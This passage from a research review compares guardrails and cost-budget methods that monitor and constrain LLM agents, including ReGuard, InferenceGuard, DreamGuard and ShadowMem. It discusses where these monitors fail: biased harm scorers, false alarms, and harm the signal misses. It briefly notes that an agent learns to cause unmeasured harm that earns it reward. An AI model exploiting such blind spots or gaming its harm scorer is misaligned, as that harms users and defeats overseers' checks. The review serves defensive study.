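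The shopping results are more limited. The agent could remove at most five items, and ReGuard brought 7 of 8 starting carts under the limit. GPT-4o also succeeded with 7, without extra training, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with 5. In the one example that Pandya and colleagues illustrate, GPT-4o removed the most expensive items first and ReGuard didn't. Because the total can only fall, the worst total still to come is always the next one. An agent that minimised its worst moment at every step would therefore have started with the most expensive item. But success depended only on the final total, and both carts ended at \$40.94.

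All the guarded agents were small open models, well behind those of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A stronger agent would probably need less help on tasks this simple, so a developer can't infer from these gains what ReGuard would add to a current system.

### Looking ahead within a single reply

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the worst-moment criterion to individual tokens. Its harm signal $h$ is $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability a classifier gives that the text so far is offensive. The classifier learned to recognise offensive language from about 58 million tweets. After each token, a small network reads the language model's internal state and predicts the highest $h$ that will occur if the model keeps choosing its most likely token. Like the humanoid robot's headlight, the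 network predicts the result of one fixed policy, not of the best one.

They trained one version of this network on the worst moment and another on $h$ at the end of the reply, so neither version used a sum. On replies from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the worst-moment version recognised 98 percent of the unsafe replies and 75 percent of the safe ones, compared with 96 and 84 percent for the final-outcome version. Across five models, the worst-moment version also warned earlier, giving its first correct warning after 7 to 12 tokens on average, compared with 10 to 29 for the final-outcome version.

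Some of the extra false alarms may be correct warnings. Karnik and Bansal counted a reply as safe if the classifier passed the finished text, but a reply can be offensive halfway through and still end mildly enough to pass. A network that predicts the worst moment is right to flag such a reply.

The network can also steer the model's replies. When the predicted value gets too close to the limit, a filter tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the one with the best value. The test used prompts that led to offensive replies without steering. Steering with the worst-moment version made between 54 and 85 percent of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The final-outcome version was within about 6 percentage points of the worst-moment version on four of the five models. On the fifth, Falcon-7B, it reached only 29 percent, compared with 54 percent for the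 worst-moment version.

The classifier that supplied the training signal also scored these results, and it detects only offensiveness. After one disturbing prompt, the steered model produced text asking readers to put themselves "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which counts as a success because it is inoffensive. Karnik and Bansal also measured how closely replies related to their prompts, and on every model the worst-moment version scored lower than two earlier steering methods.

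### Budgets for harmful text

Work on harm budgets for language models began with training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. In 2023, Dai and colleagues added a harm budget to this method and called the result Safe RLHF. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard constrained problem for language models. In its description, one model scores how helpful a reply is, another scores how harmful it is, and training maximises average helpfulness while a Lagrange multiplier keeps average harm within the budget. Each reply gets a single harm score, so its cumulative and worst-moment harm are the same. But because the budget applies to the average across prompts, harmless answers to many users can offset a very harmful answer to one.

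InferenceGuard, introduced in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), applies the limit to each reply instead. It leaves the language model unchanged and controls how the model generates text. A cost model scores the partial reply as it grows, and InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget, a form of state augmentation. At each stage it samples several possible continuations and keeps the most promising. While some budget is left, it selects for helpfulness. Once the budget runs out, a very large penalty outweighs any helpfulness. When the cost model can score only complete replies, a small network predicts from the language model's internal state whether the reply will finish within budget.

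The "almost surely" in the title means with probability 1, and Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for the problem meets this standard. The proof assumes that costs are never negative and that some policy has a finite expected penalty, which requires a way of replying that stays within the budget. It covers the exact solution with an infinite penalty, whereas the working system uses a finite penalty, an estimated value and a limited number of samples. The guarantee also concerns only the costs that the cost model assigns, so a dangerous reply that is assigned a cost of zero counts as within budget and does not violate it.

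With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 percent of replies within the limit for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had it. A refusal would probably have been within budget for almost any prompt, so the other 9 percent most likely failed because none of the continuations sampled from Alpaca were safe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that having the right selection rule does not establish how many samples it will need.

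They also tested several rival methods with a fixed penalty on harm. Some had reasonable average harm, but all of them exceeded the budget on some replies and were needlessly cautious on others that were already safe. With Beaver, InferenceGuard's highest total was just under the budget, as expected of a system that gains by using its allowance. One rival, ARGS, stayed within budget mostly by giving very short answers. If ordinary text counts as even slightly harmful, length alone can exhaust a summed budget, though it would never break a worst-moment limit.

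### Pricing harm during training

More recent work trains models and agents against cost limits, often with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found that this step can cancel the weight placed on harm. Suppose two replies are equally helpful, but one has a cost of 1 and the other has none. With a weight of 0.5 their scores are −0.5 and 0, and with a weight of 5 they are −5 and 0. Standardising turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the tenfold increase in weight has no effect.

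A biased harm scorer caused a second failure, because its bias determined the outcome regardless of the budget the designers chose. If the budget allows 5 percent of replies to be harmful and the true rate is 4 percent, but the scorer flags 12 percent, the penalty weight on harm keeps rising even though the model is within its budget. If the scorer flags only 2 percent when the true rate is 9 percent, the penalty weight falls to zero and the harm continues.

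*Safety as a Budget* labels a few hundred training replies, uses them to correct the scorer, and applies the penalty so that standardising doesn't remove it. On new prompts, harmful replies fell from 8.9 percent under ordinary GRPO to 4.8 percent, and the rate improved in every training run. The models answered questions about images and text, so the result doesn't cover long tasks with tools. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar penalty to robots and standardises reward and cost separately before combining them.

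*Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a model for business software, uses a stricter rule in part of its training. The developers withhold a tool that the agent needs, so the agent has to explain the problem to a simulated customer or ask for information. If it makes any premature call that changes data, such as issuing a refund, its reward for that turn is zero. This is a worst-moment rule with a flat penalty, since five premature refunds score the same as one. The agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned, so the rule barely penalizes an agent that expects a reward near zero.

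Another option is to train agents without harm scores. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents on comparisons between pairs of complete trajectories, and reports up to 50 percent less harmful behaviour. Nobody has to score each step, but the person or model comparing the trajectories still chooses, in effect, between a sum and a maximum. If that evaluator mainly notices the worst action, the agent will learn something close to a worst-moment criterion, and the designers may not know it.

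### Combining present danger with earlier signs

An agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a guardrail with two scores. Before each action, a small network updates its summary of the run so far, then estimates whether the action is hazardous in itself and whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

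Lin and colleagues describe the second score as a measure of accumulating risk, but it doesn't add up harms. For a step that comes $k$ steps before the first hazardous action, the training target is

$$y = e^{-(k-1)/\rho} \quad\text{for } 1 \le k \le K,$$

and zero for anything earlier. If we write $\gamma$ for $e^{-1/\rho}$, the target is $\gamma^{k-1}$. That is almost the discounted worst-moment value from El-Hajj and colleagues, in which a doomed state $k$ steps from failure has value $\gamma^k$. The score therefore indicates how close the first hazard is, and hazards more than $K$ steps away have no effect on it.

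The accumulation comes afterwards. DreamGuard keeps two averages of this score, one over the last few steps and one that gradually forgets the past. It combines them with the immediate-hazard score $p_1$ roughly as

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_1)(1 - w_2 p_2)(1 - w_3 p_3),$$

where $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the two averages and the $w$'s are weights. With all weights at 1, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.79, so several weak signals can add up to a strong one. The guardrail holds an action if $S$ reaches a threshold, and blocks it outright if the immediate-hazard score is high enough alone.

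Lin and colleagues take the highest $S$ from each of a set of safe runs and set the threshold so that only a small share of those peaks exceed it. This limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run. But $S$ has more chances to exceed the threshold in a longer run, so a threshold set from short runs would probably stop long ones too often.

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. On new runs from that benchmark, it caught 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 3.7 percent of safe ones. These rates are consistent with a test set of 27 runs of each kind, in which one run would change either rate by nearly 4 percentage points. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 10 to 29 percent of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

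On one of those benchmarks, Lin and colleagues removed each score in turn. Without the immediate-hazard score, the guardrail caught 38 percent of unsafe runs instead of 77. Without the longer-range score, it caught 83 percent, but false alarms rose from 10 to 25 percent and fewer warnings came before the first hazardous step. On these mostly short-range dangers, the longer-range score improved the timing and precision of warnings but did not increase the number of dangers detected.

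### Rewarding a memory for later decisions

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use written notes instead of a numerical summary. In their system, ShadowMem, one component records facts that matter for safety, and another reads the notes and approves or rejects each action. A note that a file is confidential may be useless at first and essential three turns later, when the agent tries to email the file to an outsider. Rewarding notes only for the next decision would teach the system to discard such facts. The notes at turn $t$ therefore earn

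$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{decision } k \text{ is correct}] .$$

This is a discounted sum of correct decisions rather than of harm, so stopping a data leak counts as much as allowing a harmless file search.

Wang and colleagues tried several discount factors. The attack success rate was 12.5 percent with $\gamma = 0$, 8.3 percent with factors from 0.25 to 0.5, and 16.7 percent with 0.99. They attribute the higher rate at 0.99 to noise from distant turns. These percentages fit a test with 24 attacks, of which three, two and four succeeded. A difference of one or two attacks is too small to establish that a moderate discount factor is better. The system also completed fewer harmless tasks at 0.99, 83 percent instead of 94.

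With the default discount factor of 0.25, a decision three turns later has a weight of 1.6 percent, and one ten turns later has less than a millionth. The attacks lasted 3.4 turns on average, so notes seldom had to be useful for long. ShadowMem still let through only 7.1 percent of attacks with six or more turns, the longest of which had 24. Perhaps a note that helps with one decision tends to survive until the next, and so lasts longer than the reward alone would encourage. A job with thousands of steps would be a much harder test of this.

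### Who supplies the harm signal?

A simulator can exactly measure distance in driving tasks and money in shopping tasks, but most office work has no such exact measure. Pandya and colleagues say that simulators with reliable safety outcomes don't yet exist for many kinds of agent. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies agents with a strict spending limit. Their costs are also easy to obtain because every tool has a listed price, whereas the harm done by a misleading email or a careless change to someone's access rights has none.

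*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys some substitutes. In ToolEmu, a testing system from 2024, a language model imitates the tools, so a risky action has no real consequences, but the harm is only as realistic as the imitation. Labels on the tools are another substitute. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, though these marks are only advisory under the specification. The marks also describe the tool, not the situation. The same destructive tool may be used to delete a temporary file or the only copy of a hospital's records.

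Language models can label individual steps, but their reliability varies widely. In the driving test, GPT-5 with minimal thinking approved only 2 percent of the safe actions, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters approved 95 percent of both the safe and the unsafe actions. Newer models may judge better, and people can check their labels. For DreamGuard, two people reviewed the labels a language model proposed. For ShadowMem, human checks found a model's labels 98.1 percent accurate. In both projects, however, the labellers had rules or a known attack to guide them, which they would not have when labelling an agent's ordinary work for a company.

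Errors in the signal affect the two criteria differently. If a monitor wrongly reports a breach on 0.1 percent of harmless steps, a 10,000-step job will have about ten false reports. Under a sum, designers who know the error rate can subtract ten from the expected total. Under a worst-moment rule with a flat penalty, the job will almost certainly count as a breach, and subtraction can't correct this. Random errors in a graded signal largely cancel in a sum but raise the maximum. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10,000 readings on a steady, harmless run will typically be almost 4 units too high.

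A small constant bias distorts a sum more than a maximum. If each of 10,000 readings is 0.01 too high, the maximum is off by 0.01 and the sum by 100. Designers who distrust their harm signal therefore need to know how it goes wrong before they choose between the two. Neither criterion helps with harm that the signal misses altogether, and an agent that earns reward by causing such harm will learn to cause more of it.

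For digital work, designers can measure some consequences directly, such as money spent, who can open a file and whether a backup exists. Others depend on how people react, perhaps months later. Pandya and colleagues suggest that harm could be defined by explicit rules, written principles, other models acting as checkers, or simulations that evaluate an action after its effects have appeared. These sources may conflict, and the people affected may also disagree. A hospital might count an hour without patient records as a serious harm, while its software supplier counts it as routine maintenance. ReGuard's training fixes one definition, so a guardrail like it would need retraining to switch from the supplier's view to the hospital's.
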